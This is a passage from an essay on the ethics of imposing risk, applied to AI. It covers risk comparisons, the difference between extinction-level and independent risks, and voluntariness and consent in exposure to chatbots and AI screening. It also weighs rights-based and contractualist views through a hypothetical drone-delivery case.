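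Davis's table was also one-sided, because it compared the school's risk only with larger ones. Even the smallest everyday risk in the table was 17 times the school's. Sandman (1993), in *Is This a Good Risk Comparison?*, advises speakers to check whether they have included any risks smaller than the one under discussion. A speaker who only wanted to show how large a risk of 0.23 in a million is could have put it between a larger risk and a smaller one.

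Johnson (2002), in *Stability and Inoculation of Risk Comparisons' Effects Under Conflict*, repeated the experiment with the same materials. The comparison and the critique again moved opinion in opposite directions, but by much less. Demographics and general beliefs, such as how likely a carcinogen is to cause cancer, influenced the verdicts more. In another version, the defence expert dismissed the likely criticisms in advance, and jurors then seemed less inclined to change their minds when they read the critique. So an AI company's comparison with driving may persuade more people if the company answers the objections first, although this would not make the objections any weaker.

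### The same expected deaths, but a different loss

If everyone in the world took a vaccine that gave each person an independent one-in-a-million chance of dying, the expected death toll would be the same as for Häggström's AI model, which has a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone. Each person faces one micromort either way, and with N = 8 billion people and p = 0.000001, the expected number of deaths is Np = 8,000 in both cases. But the vaccine would almost certainly kill close to 8,000 people, whereas the AI would kill either everyone or no one.

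| | Vaccine (independent risks) | AI model (one shared risk) |
|---|---|---|
| Each person's chance of death | 1 in a million | 1 in a million |
| Expected deaths | 8,000 | 8,000 |
| Standard deviation of the death toll | about 89 | about 8 million |
| Chance that nobody dies | about 1 in 10^3,474 | 999,999 in a million |
| Chance that everyone dies | 1 in 10^48,000,000,000 | 1 in a million |

The standard deviation measures how far the toll is likely to be from its average. It is √(Np(1 − p)) for the vaccine and N√(p(1 − p)) for the AI model. The vaccine will almost certainly kill between 7,700 and 8,300 people. With the AI model, either nobody dies or everybody does, so a toll of 8,000 is impossible.

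Which risk is worse depends on what matters besides the expected number of deaths. Someone who cares only about each living person's chance of survival has no reason to prefer either. Someone who thinks it especially wrong to do something that is practically certain to kill people might prefer the AI model, which will probably harm nobody. But if the vaccine killed 8,000 people, almost eight billion survivors could compensate the families, find out what went wrong and withdraw the vaccine. Extinction would leave nobody to do any of this, and would end every language and institution and prevent all future generations.

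Häggström shows how much counting future generations can change the calculation. He cites a conservative estimate by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that 10^16 people could yet live on Earth. If extinction counts as the loss of all of them, a one-in-a-million chance of it means an expected loss of 10 billion lives instead of 8,000. Häggström has some sympathy for this reasoning but considers it an impractical detour, because including hypothetical people in such sums is controversial and the prospect of AI killing everyone now alive seems to him reason enough to act.

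The distinction also doesn't require the general aversion to large accidents that Rheinberger and Treich doubted. Someone without that aversion can still think extinction is worse than the number of deaths alone would make it, because a society can recover from losing 1,000 people but not from extinction. One micromort accurately measures the danger the AI model adds for each person, but a government deciding whether to allow the release would also need to know that the deaths would come all at once.

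### How the choice of unit can reverse the answer

Whether flying is safer than driving depends on the unit. Official figures in Hansard (2002), the record of the British parliament, give six deaths per 100 million passenger journeys by air in 1999 and four by car. For the same year, Plus gives 0.02 deaths per billion passenger kilometres by air and 2.8 by car. Flying was therefore 140 times safer per kilometre but one and a half times as deadly per journey, mainly because flights are much longer than car journeys. The result per journey is also unstable because few people die in air crashes in most years, and in 1998 the figure for air was zero.

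Plus points out that deaths per kilometre are the right measure for a traveller who has to get from London to Edinburgh, because the distance is fixed. But both rates must also count the same thing. In *Is it safer to fly or drive?*, Evans, Frick and Schwing examined the widely quoted American rates of 0.6 deaths per billion miles by air and 24 by road. The air rate counts passengers killed per passenger mile, while the road rate counts everyone killed per vehicle mile. The road rate is also an average over all roads, although the drives that could replace a flight are mostly on rural interstate highways. Risk also varies with the driver. In its notes on published risk tables, the Chemical Manufacturers Association warned that speeding home from a party just before dawn is about 100 times as dangerous as driving to the supermarket.

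Sometimes two units are both correct but suit different people. *Science, Values, and Risk* (Kunreuther and Slovic, 1997) gives the example of American coal mines, where accidental deaths per ton of coal fell sharply between 1950 and 1970, while deaths per employee rose slightly. A government that needs a certain amount of coal may look at deaths per ton, and a union leader at deaths per employee. Similarly, if a new AI agent makes half as many harmful mistakes per task but people give it ten times as many tasks, it does five times as much harm in total. Its developer can truthfully advertise the lower rate per task, but the total matters more to bystanders.

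Leaving out the period of time is an easy mistake, and the 1988 manual contains an example. Covello and colleagues give the risk from the Evanston plant as 0.007 extra cancers per 3,500 people, or two in a million. They describe this as a yearly risk when they introduce the scenario, but as a risk over 70 years in several of the statements they wrote for the manager. In one statement, the manager tells residents that lightning is at least 140 times as great a risk. The manual's appendix puts deaths from lightning at 0.5 per million Americans a year. That is a quarter of the plant's risk if the plant's figure is yearly, and about 17 times the plant's risk if the figure covers 70 years, so neither reading gives 140.

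A comparison between AI and another risk can give opposite answers depending on how the risks are measured, even when the arithmetic is correct. Suppose that the world's AI companies together release one powerful model a week, and that each release exposes everyone to one micromort. Suppose also that a woman spends 300 hours a year in a car. The RAC Foundation, a British motoring research charity, gives a rate of 100 deaths per billion traveller hours by car, which is 0.1 micromorts an hour. Over a year, AI is the greater danger to her, at 52 micromorts against 30. Per hour of exposure, car travel is about 17 times as dangerous, because she is exposed to the AI models for all 8,760 hours of the year. If a company compares its one release with her year of car travel, the release carries one-thirtieth of the risk.

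An hourly rate helps people decide about a risk they can take in smaller amounts, as this woman could by driving less. She cannot spend fewer hours exposed to a model that might kill everyone, so the hourly figure makes her danger look small without helping her reduce it. The risk per release is the right figure for a company deciding whether to release a model. A regulator responsible for the whole industry needs the yearly total, because the risks from separate releases add up.

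## What makes exposure to an AI system voluntary?

Psychologists who asked people to rate the voluntariness of risks largely let them decide what "voluntary" meant. People can avoid almost any risk if they accept the burden of doing so. A nervous flyer can stay at home, and the resident of a smoggy city can move away. In a 1997 essay, *A Note on "Voluntary" Versus "Involuntary" Risks*, Cass Sunstein argued that when people call a risk involuntary, they usually mean that those who face it lack information about it, that avoiding it would be too burdensome, or that it brings too little benefit.

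Information and cost affect how freely people can choose a risk, but the benefit test measures whether they gain from it. A compulsory vaccine leaves people little choice, yet most of them gain more from it than they lose. A person can also knowingly take a foolish risk for almost no benefit. People who call a risk involuntary because they get nothing out of it are probably objecting to how the risk is distributed.

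Sunstein also treated whether the state may stop people from running a risk as a separate question from whether it should try to reduce that risk. An informed adult's wish to climb mountains is a good reason not to ban climbing, but it is no reason to stop inspecting ropes. Similarly, hardly anyone thinks hospitals should do less to prevent deaths in childbirth because women accept the dangers when they decide to have a child.

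Voluntariness matters mainly in deciding whether to ban something. Sunstein concluded that voluntariness deserves no special weight when a government decides which risks to reduce, and that officials should look directly at information, cost and benefit. If people don't know about a risk, a warning may be enough. If they know but can't afford to avoid it, a regulator may be able to remove it more cheaply than they can. An official who accounts for these facts and then gives the deaths extra weight because they were "involuntary" counts the same facts twice. A chatbot's popularity may therefore be a reason not to ban it, but does not excuse its developer from fixing a dangerous fault.

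### Who may complain

Counting harms leaves out a question that many people care about, which is whether the injured person has a complaint against whoever created the risk. Voorhoeve (2007), in *Scanlon on Substantive Responsibility*, describes a choice in which the amount of harm is the same either way. Officials have to dig up hazardous material in a town, and the dust will damage the lungs of anyone who is nearby outdoors. They can afford one of two campaigns:

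- **Inform Everyone** sends a standard warning to every resident. All of them stay indoors except one, Curious, who visits the site because the warning has made her want to see it.
- **Vivid Warning** uses frightening pictures that would keep even Curious at home. But the pictures cost more, so the campaign misses one resident, Walker, who goes out for his daily stroll.

Each policy leaves one person with the same severe lung disease, so the number of injuries is no reason to prefer either. Voorhoeve expects most people to choose Inform Everyone, because Curious could have avoided the harm and Walker could not. He cites Starr's work and the 1978 Oregon survey as evidence that people give priority to preventing harms that others can't avoid. That evidence is weaker than he suggests, but the judgement about Curious and Walker is persuasive without it.

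Sunstein could accept the judgement too, since Walker lacks information and Curious doesn't. But the missing information matters because it gives Walker a complaint that Curious lacks, not because it makes his disease any worse than hers. The best reply to Sunstein is that consent, or at least a fair chance to refuse, affects what people owe one another as well as how much harm occurs.

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon used an earlier version of the case in lectures from 1986, published as *The Significance of Choice*. In his version, a woman hears the warnings, sneaks past the guards and climbs the fence to get a better look. One explanation of why she can't complain is that by choosing to go in "she laid down her right to complain". Scanlon calls this the Forfeiture View and rejects it. He thinks whether she can complain depends on whether the officials did enough for her, by giving her the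 opportunity to avoid the danger under good conditions. To show the difference, he imagines a man who hears the warning, forgets it, and is exercising in his yard when the trucks go by. The man never decided to take the risk, but Scanlon thinks he has no complaint either if the officials did enough to warn and protect him.

This brings Scanlon closer to Sunstein than the reply first suggests. Both look at the conditions in which people choose, and neither gives the act of choosing any weight of its own. But Scanlon asks whether an arrangement can be justified to each person it affects, so a large benefit to the town would not by itself answer Walker.

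Voorhoeve doubts that Scanlon can explain the difference between the two residents. If a warning is valuable only because it makes injury less likely, it was worth nothing to Curious, who would have been safer without it. Scanlon answers that people in general have reason to want such a warning. Voorhoeve replies that officials can predict how a population will respond to different warnings, and have no good excuse for ignoring those predictions. He would judge people's opportunities by the outcomes open to them and by how well placed they are, given their dispositions, to reach the good ones. On this view, if a developer's records show that some users ignore a warning, the developer has to consider those users when deciding whether the warning is enough.

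People who choose a risk also keep more of their complaints than the Forfeiture View implies. Scanlon points out that the woman who climbed the fence keeps her claim to medical treatment unless a justified policy removes it. The officials in his story had a strong reason to move the waste, which would otherwise have seeped into the water supply. They also wetted it down, covered the trucks and worked when few people were about. A company that creates a hazard for no good reason, or takes no precautions, can't make up for it by warning people.

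### Six people exposed to AI

Sunstein's three tests give different results for different people, even when the software is the same. The table shows how they apply in a typical case.

| Person exposed | Information | Cost of avoiding the risk | Benefit to that person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult who uses a chatbot | Knows that it makes mistakes, less about its use of data | Low for a separate app, higher for built-in features | Direct |
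| Child who uses a chatbot | Poor | Depends on parents, school and friends | Direct, but hard for the child to judge |
| Worker told to use AI | Often good | Possibly the job | Shared with the employer |
| Job applicant screened by AI | Often none | Giving up the vacancy | Small or none |
| Neighbour of a data centre | Partial | Moving house | Small |
| Person who never uses AI | Varies | No complete way out | Indirect |

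Adults who choose to use a chatbot take the most voluntary of these risks. In a February 2026 survey of 5,119 US adults, reported in *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), about nine in ten had heard at least a little about chatbots, but about half never used one. Six in ten of these non-users gave lack of interest as a major reason, and roughly seven in ten thought they were unlikely to start within a year. Many people therefore still seem to lose little by not using a chatbot.

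A person can have heard of chatbots without knowing how often they are wrong or what a company does with the conversations. In a later article, *Responsibility and the Value of Choice*, Scanlon contrasts a person who agrees to a demand without realising it with a climber who signs a waiver at a gym. The climber's signature is much better evidence of consent, because she signed a statement that she understands the risks. Even so, the waiver covers only injuries not caused by the gym's negligence. Similarly, an adult who knows that chatbots make mistakes has little complaint about an ordinary wrong answer, but she has a strong one if the developer knew that the chatbot gave dangerous medical advice and did not fix it.

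Avoiding AI is harder when a company builds it into a product that people already use. According to Consumer Reports' *How to Turn Off AI Tools Like Gemini, Apple Intelligence, Copilot*, what people must do or give up to avoid it varies widely. An iPhone owner can switch off Apple's AI features with one setting. Google doesn't let people entirely turn off the AI-written answers in its search engine, but they can click through to a page of ordinary links or use another search engine. A single Gmail setting turns off everything related to AI, but it also turns off the spelling and grammar check. Meta offers no way to disable its AI completely, so avoiding it means leaving Facebook and Instagram, and perhaps losing touch with people there.

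How hard it is to opt out can also depend on whether people know that they can. Microsoft added its AI assistant, Copilot, to its Microsoft 365 office software and raised the yearly price of a personal plan from $109 to $159. Australia's competition regulator, the ACCC, alleges in *Microsoft in court for allegedly misleading millions of Australians* that the company told about 2.7 million subscribers they must either accept Copilot at a higher price or cancel. The regulator alleges that Microsoft did not disclose a third option, which was to keep the existing plan without Copilot at a lower price (Neilson, 2025, *Microsoft tricked customers into paying higher for AI, ACCC alleges*). If the allegation is right, a subscriber who deliberately paid the extra $50 but was unaware of the cheaper plan did not choose Copilot in any useful sense.

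A child's wish to use a chatbot doesn't show that she understands it. Pew Research Center's *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence* (2023, since updated) includes a May 2025 survey of parents. As far as they knew, 3% of children aged 5 to 7 used AI chatbots, rising to 15% at ages 11 and 12. Among teenagers aged 13 to 17, who answered for themselves that autumn, 64% used chatbots, and 12% used them for emotional support or advice. A parent's permission can make the use acceptable, but it is the parent's choice rather than the child's. Friends and schools also affect how hard it is to refuse. About six in ten teenagers said that students at their school used chatbots to cheat at least somewhat often, so a pupil who abstains may fall behind classmates who use them.

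Children are also the clearest case in which the state may stop people from running a risk. Scanlon thinks that restricting people for their own good is easiest to justify when a bad choice could do very serious harm, when circumstances make their choices a poor protection against it, when they lose little by not choosing, and when the tendency to choose badly is so common that the rule doesn't mark any group as inferior. A ban on chatbots that present themselves as a 9-year-old's best friend could meet all four. A ban on using a chatbot for homework is harder to defend, because the likely harm is smaller and the child might lose something useful.

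A worker whose manager tells her to use AI may know its faults better than anyone because she corrects them every day, but the consequences of refusing make it hard for her to say no. The survey by Gottfried and colleagues found that 38% of employed adults used chatbots for tasks at work, but that figure combines people who were keen to try them with people whose employer insisted. Workers may also be unable to turn AI off themselves. On a work computer, disabling Copilot in Microsoft's office programs may require a systems administrator, according to Consumer Reports.

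Extra pay could make it fairer to expose workers to an unreliable AI system. Scanlon imagines a society without large inequalities that needs some people to work overtime and offers a bonus large enough to attract volunteers. People who prefer money to leisure accept and the others go home, which makes the scheme much easier to justify than compulsory overtime. An employer could recruit people to test the AI system in the same way. But the example depends on the absence of large inequalities. If a worker badly needs the money, accepting the bonus doesn't show that she had a reasonable alternative.

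The job applicant's exposure is less voluntary by every test. She may not know that a program read her application or how it scored her. The only sure way to avoid the program is not to apply, and if other employers use similar ones, she will face the same choice elsewhere. The employer gains by screening people cheaply, while a qualified applicant whom the program wrongly rejects loses a job. Choosing to compete for a job is not the same as agreeing to let a program with unknown faults decide whether anyone reads her application, though someone could cite that choice to call the risk voluntary.

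Whether a data centre's neighbour is exposed to it voluntarily depends heavily on who arrived first. The neighbour may have to put up with noise, exhaust from backup generators and perhaps higher electricity bills. Someone who bought a cheap house beside a working data centre could inspect the site, compare other houses and take the discount as compensation. Someone who already lived there when the company broke ground had none of these opportunities, and may find that the house has lost value just when she wants to sell it. The existing resident therefore has a much stronger complaint than the buyer, even though both hear the same noise. The buyer can still object to changes she never agreed to, such as the company doubling the number of generators a year later.

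A person who tries never to use AI may still end up using it. In the survey by Gottfried and colleagues, six in ten adults said they read AI summaries in search results, while about half never used a chatbot, so at least roughly one in ten read the summaries but never used a chatbot. Another tenth weren't sure whether they had read such summaries, which makes the summaries hard for them to refuse. Avoiding AI completely would not remove every risk either. The fact-checking site PolitiFact explained in 2025 that if a Facebook user posts a public photo and names a friend who has no account in the caption, Meta could train its AI on the photo and the caption.

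Other harms reach people through the economy. The Next Web (2026) reported that Meta and Microsoft cut a combined 23,000 jobs in a single day in April 2026, and that both gave AI investment as the reason. The owner of a café near one of their offices could lose half her customers even if she has never used a chatbot. She might also benefit from AI, for example if it helps discover a drug she later needs. That benefit would count on Sunstein's third test, but she would still have no way to refuse the risk. People would also have no way to refuse the risk of a global catastrophe.

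### Choice without control

People can choose to use an AI system without being able to control it, as airline passengers choose to fly, or have some control over a risk from AI that they did not choose, as pedestrians do with traffic. Suppose that a self-employed accountant reads about an AI agent's faults, decides that the time it saves is worth the risk, and lets it answer clients' emails overnight. She has taken on her risk voluntarily. But if the agent sends one client's tax return to another while she is asleep, she can't do anything about it until after the message has arrived. Formula 1 drivers are in a milder version of this position. They choose to race but say that they have less control over their cars than they would like, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Americans Want to Feel in Control of AI*.

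Suppose that a council orders a clerk to use AI to draft its letters, overruling his objection. He did not choose the risk of being blamed for a bad letter. But he sees every draft before it goes out and can correct it or throw it away, so he has much more control over the mistakes than the accountant has, provided that he has the time. If he must approve 200 letters in an eight-hour day, he has less than two and a half minutes for each. *Healthy distrust in AI systems* (Paaßen, Alpsancar et al., 2025) mentions research on automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automatic systems, for instance under time pressure. The clerk's formal power to correct drafts may therefore do little to protect him or the people who receive the letters.

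The two problems have different remedies. The accountant needs a way to limit what the agent can do, such as a rule that holds back any message with an attachment until she has read it. The clerk needs the right to refuse the tool, or at least a say in how the council uses it. If the council responded to his objection by adding another approval button, he would have more control over the tool, and probably more work, but not the choice he asked for.

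Surveys can blur the difference between choosing whether to be exposed to AI and being able to protect oneself afterwards. Pew Research Center's *AI in Americans' lives* reports that most Americans feel they have "little or no control" over their exposure to AI, which is mostly a finding about choice. In the 2024 surveys that Pew summarised, nearly half or more of both the public and AI experts felt this lack of control, and more than half of each group wanted more control. The experts presumably know far more about AI than the public does, so better information would not be enough to give people a choice.

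### One person's risk is another's danger

The German sociologist Niklas Luhmann held that people take a risk when damage may result from their own decisions, and face a danger when it may come from outside. He used this distinction to separate those who make a decision from those who only face its consequences. Paaßen and colleagues give the example of crossing the Atlantic in the sixteenth century. A sailor who knows about the pirates and sails anyway takes the risk of capture. A slave forced to make the same voyage faces a danger, although the chance of capture is the same.

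Paaßen and colleagues apply this to AI. A professional who uses an AI system to make decisions takes a risk, while the people the decisions affect face a danger that is hard or impossible for them to avoid. The possible losses often differ too. An employer who screens applicants by computer risks hiring the wrong person or losing a lawsuit, while an applicant may lose a year's income. The employer's directors may consider only the company's losses when they agree that the risk is worth taking.

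Luhmann ties trust to risk, because trust makes sense only for people who can decide whether to rely on something. Paaßen and colleagues conclude that it is meaningless to expect people who face the danger without that choice to trust AI, though they can still criticise the institutions that use it. Paaßen and colleagues give the example of a health insurer that sets premiums with a program for predicting illness. Independent agencies have certified the program, but the insurer makes more money if the program overestimates the risks. A customer has good reason to be suspicious, and a more accurate program would not remove the insurer's incentive.

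New knowledge and technology can turn a danger into a risk. Luhmann's example was the umbrella. Rain was just something that happened to people until umbrellas became easy to get, and now anyone who leaves home without one risks getting wet. An opt-out setting can change how people assign responsibility in the same way. Once a company offers one, it can describe everyone who leaves the AI on as having decided to accept it. Scanlon's test is a useful check on this because it depends on whether people had the opportunity to choose under good conditions. Subscribers who never hear about a cheaper plan do not have that opportunity, just as Walker did not have it when a warning never reached him.

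The word "danger" also has a drawback, because it covers both earthquakes and other people's decisions. An applicant may be as helpless before a screening program as before an earthquake, but somebody installed the program and could remove it, so she can reasonably ask that person for an explanation. Calling her exposure an imposed risk makes clear that it results from someone's decision.

Many people in the AI industry both take risks and face risks that others create. A company takes a risk when it trains a powerful model, and it also faces danger from the models its competitors train. Its managers may come to think that advanced AI will happen whatever they do. They may be right about their competitors' models, but they still decide whether to train their own.

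## When is it permissible to expose others to risk without asking them?

A company that trains a powerful AI model may endanger people who never agreed to it, but everyday activities also put others at risk without their consent. Using a toaster, for example, carries a tiny chance of starting a fire that kills a neighbour. In *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right Against Risk Imposition*, the philosopher Martin Smith (2024) uses this example to test the simplest rule, that nobody may expose another person to any risk of harm without permission. The rule would forbid using a toaster or driving a car. Philosophers call this the paralysis problem, because someone who obeyed the rule could hardly do anything.

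Decker's charge of hypocrisy against drivers who oppose AGI relies on this problem. Decker adds that if they reply that AI is riskier than driving, they have "acceded to consequentialism", the view that only the consequences of an act make it right or wrong. In *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?*, the legal scholar Barbara Fried (2015) makes a more careful argument of the same kind. She finds that many of the principles philosophers have proposed as alternatives to adding up harms still amount to adding them up. She argues that the others would rule out all action if people applied them to ordinary conduct.

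According to *Autonomous Vehicles and the Ethics of Driving*, philosophers widely assume that driving is a clear case of permissibly putting others at risk, although few have examined it closely. They have taken four main approaches to justifying driving without justifying every imposed risk. Some weigh the total expected harm of an activity against its total benefit, some hold that each person has a right against risk, some ask what each person could reasonably reject, and some ask whether people share the risks and benefits fairly.

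### A city under a drone route

One example can test all four. Suppose a delivery company wants to fly drones over a city of a million people. Over the life of the project, each resident has an independent one-in-a-million chance of dying when a drone falls. The expected number of deaths is 1,000,000 × 0.000001 = 1, and the chance that at least one resident dies is 1 − 0.999999^1,000,000, or about 63%. The project brings $20 million in benefits, but who gets them depends on the version:

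- **City:** every resident saves $20 on deliveries.
- **Region:** the drones only pass over the city, and four million people elsewhere save $5 each.
- **Owner:** the company's owner keeps the whole $20 million.

Nobody asks the residents in any version. Suppose, for simplicity, that a one-in-a-million risk of death is as bad for each resident as losing $10. The risk to the whole city is then as bad as losing $10 million.

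Someone who compares totals will approve of the flights, since $20 million is more than $10 million. The American judge Learned Hand gave this approach its best-known legal form in 1947. Under his formula, a person is negligent for omitting a precaution if its burden, B, is less than the probability of the injury, P, times the size of the loss, L (Hurd 2003, *Nonreciprocal Risk Imposition, Unjust Enrichment, and the Foundations of Tort Law*). If parachutes on the drones would prevent nine deaths in ten, they would be worth $9 million to the residents, so the company should fit them if they cost $2 million but not if they cost $15 million.

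The formula gives the same answer whoever receives the benefits. A utilitarian might object to the Owner version because an extra $20 does more good for a poor resident than for a millionaire, but that is an objection to how the company measured the total and doesn't give any individual resident a complaint. Adding up expected harm also ignores how the risk is distributed among people. Johanna Thoma, in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, describes a case in which one of two people must suffer a harm that would be equally bad for either. Tossing a coin to decide who suffers it seems fairer than picking one of them, but the total expected harm is the same.

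### Rights against risk

A right would protect the residents even when the total benefit is large. Smith explains the appeal of such a right with the example of a man who plays Russian roulette on a sleeping neighbour. The chamber is empty and the neighbour never finds out. The neighbour has suffered no injury, but the player has plainly wronged him. No amount of fun could justify the act, and a witness would have been justified in using force to stop it.

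Some philosophers explain why imposing a risk can be wrong by treating the risk itself as a harm. Rowe, in *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm?*, attributes this view to John Oberdiek among others, and illustrates it with a case in which Beth drives home drunk and narrowly misses a pedestrian, Adam, who doesn't notice. The view gives Adam a complaint, but it doesn't avoid paralysis, because if every risk is a harm, even making toast harms the neighbours by putting them at risk.

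The obvious fix is to limit the right to risks above a threshold, but this also exempts some acts that are wrong. Smith tries a threshold of one in 500,000. That is twice the risk the drones pose to each resident, so the flights would infringe nobody's right in any version of the case. But if the roulette player first picks a revolver at random from 100,000, only one of which holds a bullet, the risk to the neighbour also falls below the threshold, and the game is still wrong.

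Spreading a risk over more people can also bring it under a threshold for individual risk, even when someone is more likely to be harmed. In a case Smith takes from the philosopher David McCarthy, a man can secretly dump a toxic chemical in a pond, with a one-in-a-thousand chance of harming his only neighbour, or in a river, with a one-in-a-million chance of harming each of a million people downstream. The threshold favours the river, although someone is about 630 times as likely to be harmed there. A drone company could likewise meet the threshold by moving a dangerous route from a village to a city, where the risk to each person would be lower. *Risk Ethics*, an encyclopedia article, adds that nobody has found a credible way to derive such a threshold, and that it is implausible to set one without considering the benefits of taking the risk.

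McCarthy concludes that every imposed risk, however small, infringes a right, but that good enough reasons can justify the infringement. For example, a dying man may take medicine from someone else's stock without asking. On this view the river option is worse than the pond, as it should be, because it involves a million infringements rather than one. But people impose risks on their neighbours for reasons as trivial as wanting toast. If those reasons justify infringing a neighbour's right, the right must be even more trivial, and it would give the residents little protection against a company with $20 million at stake.

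Smith also considers what might separate driving from a very safe game of roulette. Robert Nozick answered that activities like driving have social value and are a normal part of people's lives. Smith replies that making toast would be just as innocent if hardly anyone owned a toaster, and that roulette would not become acceptable if it were an old custom. If being common were enough to make a risk acceptable, a company could justify a risky AI product by making it popular. Judith Jarvis Thomson and McCarthy pointed instead to the player's intention to create a risk. But a man with a broken toaster might play only because a stranger has promised him a slice of toast, and his act would be hardly any better even though the toast is all he wants.

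Smith's own answer is that people have a right against harms that would be a normal result of an action, meaning harms that would need no special explanation. If the gun goes off, that needs no special explanation, however many revolvers there were. If making toast burns down the house next door, something else must have gone wrong, such as a gas leak. On this account, the drone company can't determine from the probabilities alone whether it may fly its drones. A death would be abnormal if a freak mechanical failure caused it, but normal if the company's software dropped one drone in every ten million by lottery. Some AI systems resemble that software because they choose their words partly at random. If such a system occasionally emails a file to the wrong person although no part of it has broken, the leak may count as a normal result, however rare it is.

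The account works less well for large-scale activities. Smith argues that if it would be normal for somebody in a group to come to harm, it must be normal for some particular member to come to harm. Each fatal crash in America has its own explanation, such as worn brakes or a drunk driver, but a year without any would be astonishing. If a year without deaths counts as the normal result of letting people drive, the account leaves out deaths that everyone can predict. If the deaths count as normal, at least some road users have a right that nobody run the road system at all, and the problem of paralysis returns. Smith can answer that the right applies to single actions, and no single careful journey normally kills anyone. That answer is less useful to an AI company, because releasing a model is a single action that may expose a hundred million people to risk.

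### What each person could reasonably reject

Scanlon's account of choice explains why a person who ignores a fair warning may have no complaint. He also proposed a general test of right and wrong, called contractualism. As Endörfer (2025) describes it in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, an act is wrong if it would break any set of rules that nobody could reasonably reject. Each person may object only on her own behalf, and an objection fails if every alternative would burden someone else much more. Killing one man to spare ten million people a slight discomfort is therefore wrong, because none of the ten million has an objection nearly as strong as his.

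Contractualists disagree about when to assess people's objections to a risk. On the ex ante view, each person's objection depends on her prospects before the risk is taken, so a small chance of death counts as a small burden. On the ex post view, the person who dies has an objection to dying, which is just as strong if nobody knew in advance who would die.

Johann Frick defends the ex ante view with an example that Rüger (2018) examines in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*. A virus will kill a million children unless they all receive one of two vaccines. The first saves every child but paralyses one leg. The second gives each child a 99.9% chance of full health and a 0.1% chance of death, so about 1,000 will die. Suppose a healthy life scores 10, a life with one paralysed leg 8 and death 0. For any one child, say Ann, the first vaccine is worth 8 and the second 0.999 × 10 = 9.99. Anyone who cared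 only about Ann would choose the second, and the same is true of every other child. Ex post contractualists must choose the first, because some child is practically certain to die if the second is used, and that child's complaint would be stronger than a complaint about a paralysed leg. Scanlon originally took the ex post view but has since changed his mind, crediting Frick's argument.

The same reasoning applies to the City version of the drone case. Each resident bears a risk equivalent to losing $10 but gains $20, so on the ex ante view nobody can reasonably reject the flights. In the Region version, each resident loses the equivalent of $10 and gains nothing, while a ban would cost each customer only $5. The flights are therefore wrong, even though the customers' combined gain is twice the residents' combined loss. In the Owner version, a ban would cost the owner $20 million, far more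 than any one resident loses from the risk, so she has the strongest complaint and the flights are permissible. It seems perverse that the company may endanger the city to enrich one person but not to benefit four million customers.

Paying the residents would remove much of the oddity. Rahul Kumar, another defender of the ex ante view, thinks people could accept air travel under a rule that requires due care and gives anyone injured a claim to compensation. The drone company's owner could pay each resident $15 and still keep $5 million, so the residents could reasonably reject a rule that let her keep everything. The four million customers in the Region version could fund the same payments for $3.75 each and still be better off.

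Endörfer doubts that the ex ante view can explain why the payment should go to the victim. He uses Kumar's example of Jeb, an Amish farmer who doesn't fly and who loses an arm when debris falls from an aeroplane. Suppose compensating for the injury would take $500,000, and everyone under the flight path faced a one-in-a-million risk of it. An airline could pay Jeb $500,000 afterwards, or it could give everyone 50 cents in advance and pay Jeb nothing more after the accident. Both schemes are worth 50 cents to each person beforehand, so on the ex ante view nobody has a reason to reject the advance payment. Endörfer calls this callous. Most people would rather be insured, but he replies that a large enough advance payment would persuade them to accept it instead.

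The ex post view protects Jeb, but it also forbids any activity that foreseeably causes a severe injury, unless the victim receives enough compensation to make up for it. No payment can make up for being killed by a drone, so the company may not fly in any version of the case if a death is foreseeable. Endörfer counts a harm as foreseeable when each of n people faces a chance of roughly 1 in n, which he equates with near-certainty that someone will suffer it. The two differ in the drone case, where each resident faces exactly a 1-in-n chance but the chance of a death is only 63%. Among the ten million people in Jeb's position, it would be above 99.99%. The strict ban depends on where between those figures a harm becomes foreseeable, so it will be hard to apply.

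Rüger objects that the ex ante view makes too much depend on ignorance. In his example, a villain has locked 26 hostages in glass boxes, one of which is made of ordinary glass. He makes you choose whether he shoots at that box, killing the hostage inside, or at the other 25, leaving their occupants scarred but with lives worth 9.5 out of 10. If you can see that a hostage called Zeta is in the ordinary box, both kinds of contractualist tell you to save her. If the boxes are opaque, each hostage has a 1-in-26 chance of being in the ordinary one. Each hostage's prospects are then worth about 9.62 if the villain shoots at the ordinary box and 9.52 if he shoots at the others, so the ex ante view favours the killing, and Rüger can't see why opaque glass should make that difference.

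AI developers could face a similar choice. Suppose a chatbot is dangerous to people with a rare mental illness. If the developer identifies the users who have the illness, they have a very strong complaint, but if it never finds out who they are, every user has only a weak one. On Frick's view, the developer has some excuse only if finding out would cost more than anyone could reasonably expect it to spend. *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* instead proposes discounting complaints by the objective chance of harm rather than by what people know. Shooting at the ordinary box is certain to kill Zeta whether or not anyone can see her, so her complaint would keep its full strength. Rüger doubts that objective chances of this kind exist, and a developer who doesn't know them could not use them to make a decision.

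### Sharing risks and benefits

Drivers endanger one another. The American legal scholar George Fletcher (1972) argued in *Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory* that tort law, under which injured people sue for compensation, should treat such mutual risks differently from nonreciprocal ones. A risk is nonreciprocal if it is greater in degree and different in kind from those the victim imposes in return, and Fletcher held that people injured by such risks have a right to compensation. Two aeroplanes in the same airspace threaten each other about equally, so neither pilot owes the other anything for a collision unless one of them was careless. A homeowner poses no threat to an aeroplane overhead, so she should receive compensation if it crashes into her roof.

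Fletcher used this idea to explain a nineteenth-century English case in which a man's new reservoir burst into a neighbour's coal mine. The courts made him pay, although his contractors had been careless and he had not. In Fletcher's view, the decision would have gone the other way in textile country, where many mills had reservoirs and everyone lived with a similar risk of flooding. His reasoning relies on the principle that everyone has a right to roughly the same degree of security.

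The city's residents don't expose the drone company to a similar risk, so on Fletcher's account the risk is nonreciprocal in all three versions, and the company would have to compensate a victim's family. But his account doesn't show that the flights are wrong. He wrote that a violation of equal security does not entitle people to have the activity stopped, because society may need some people to bear more risk than others. He was deciding who should pay for accidents, not whether anyone may cause the risk.

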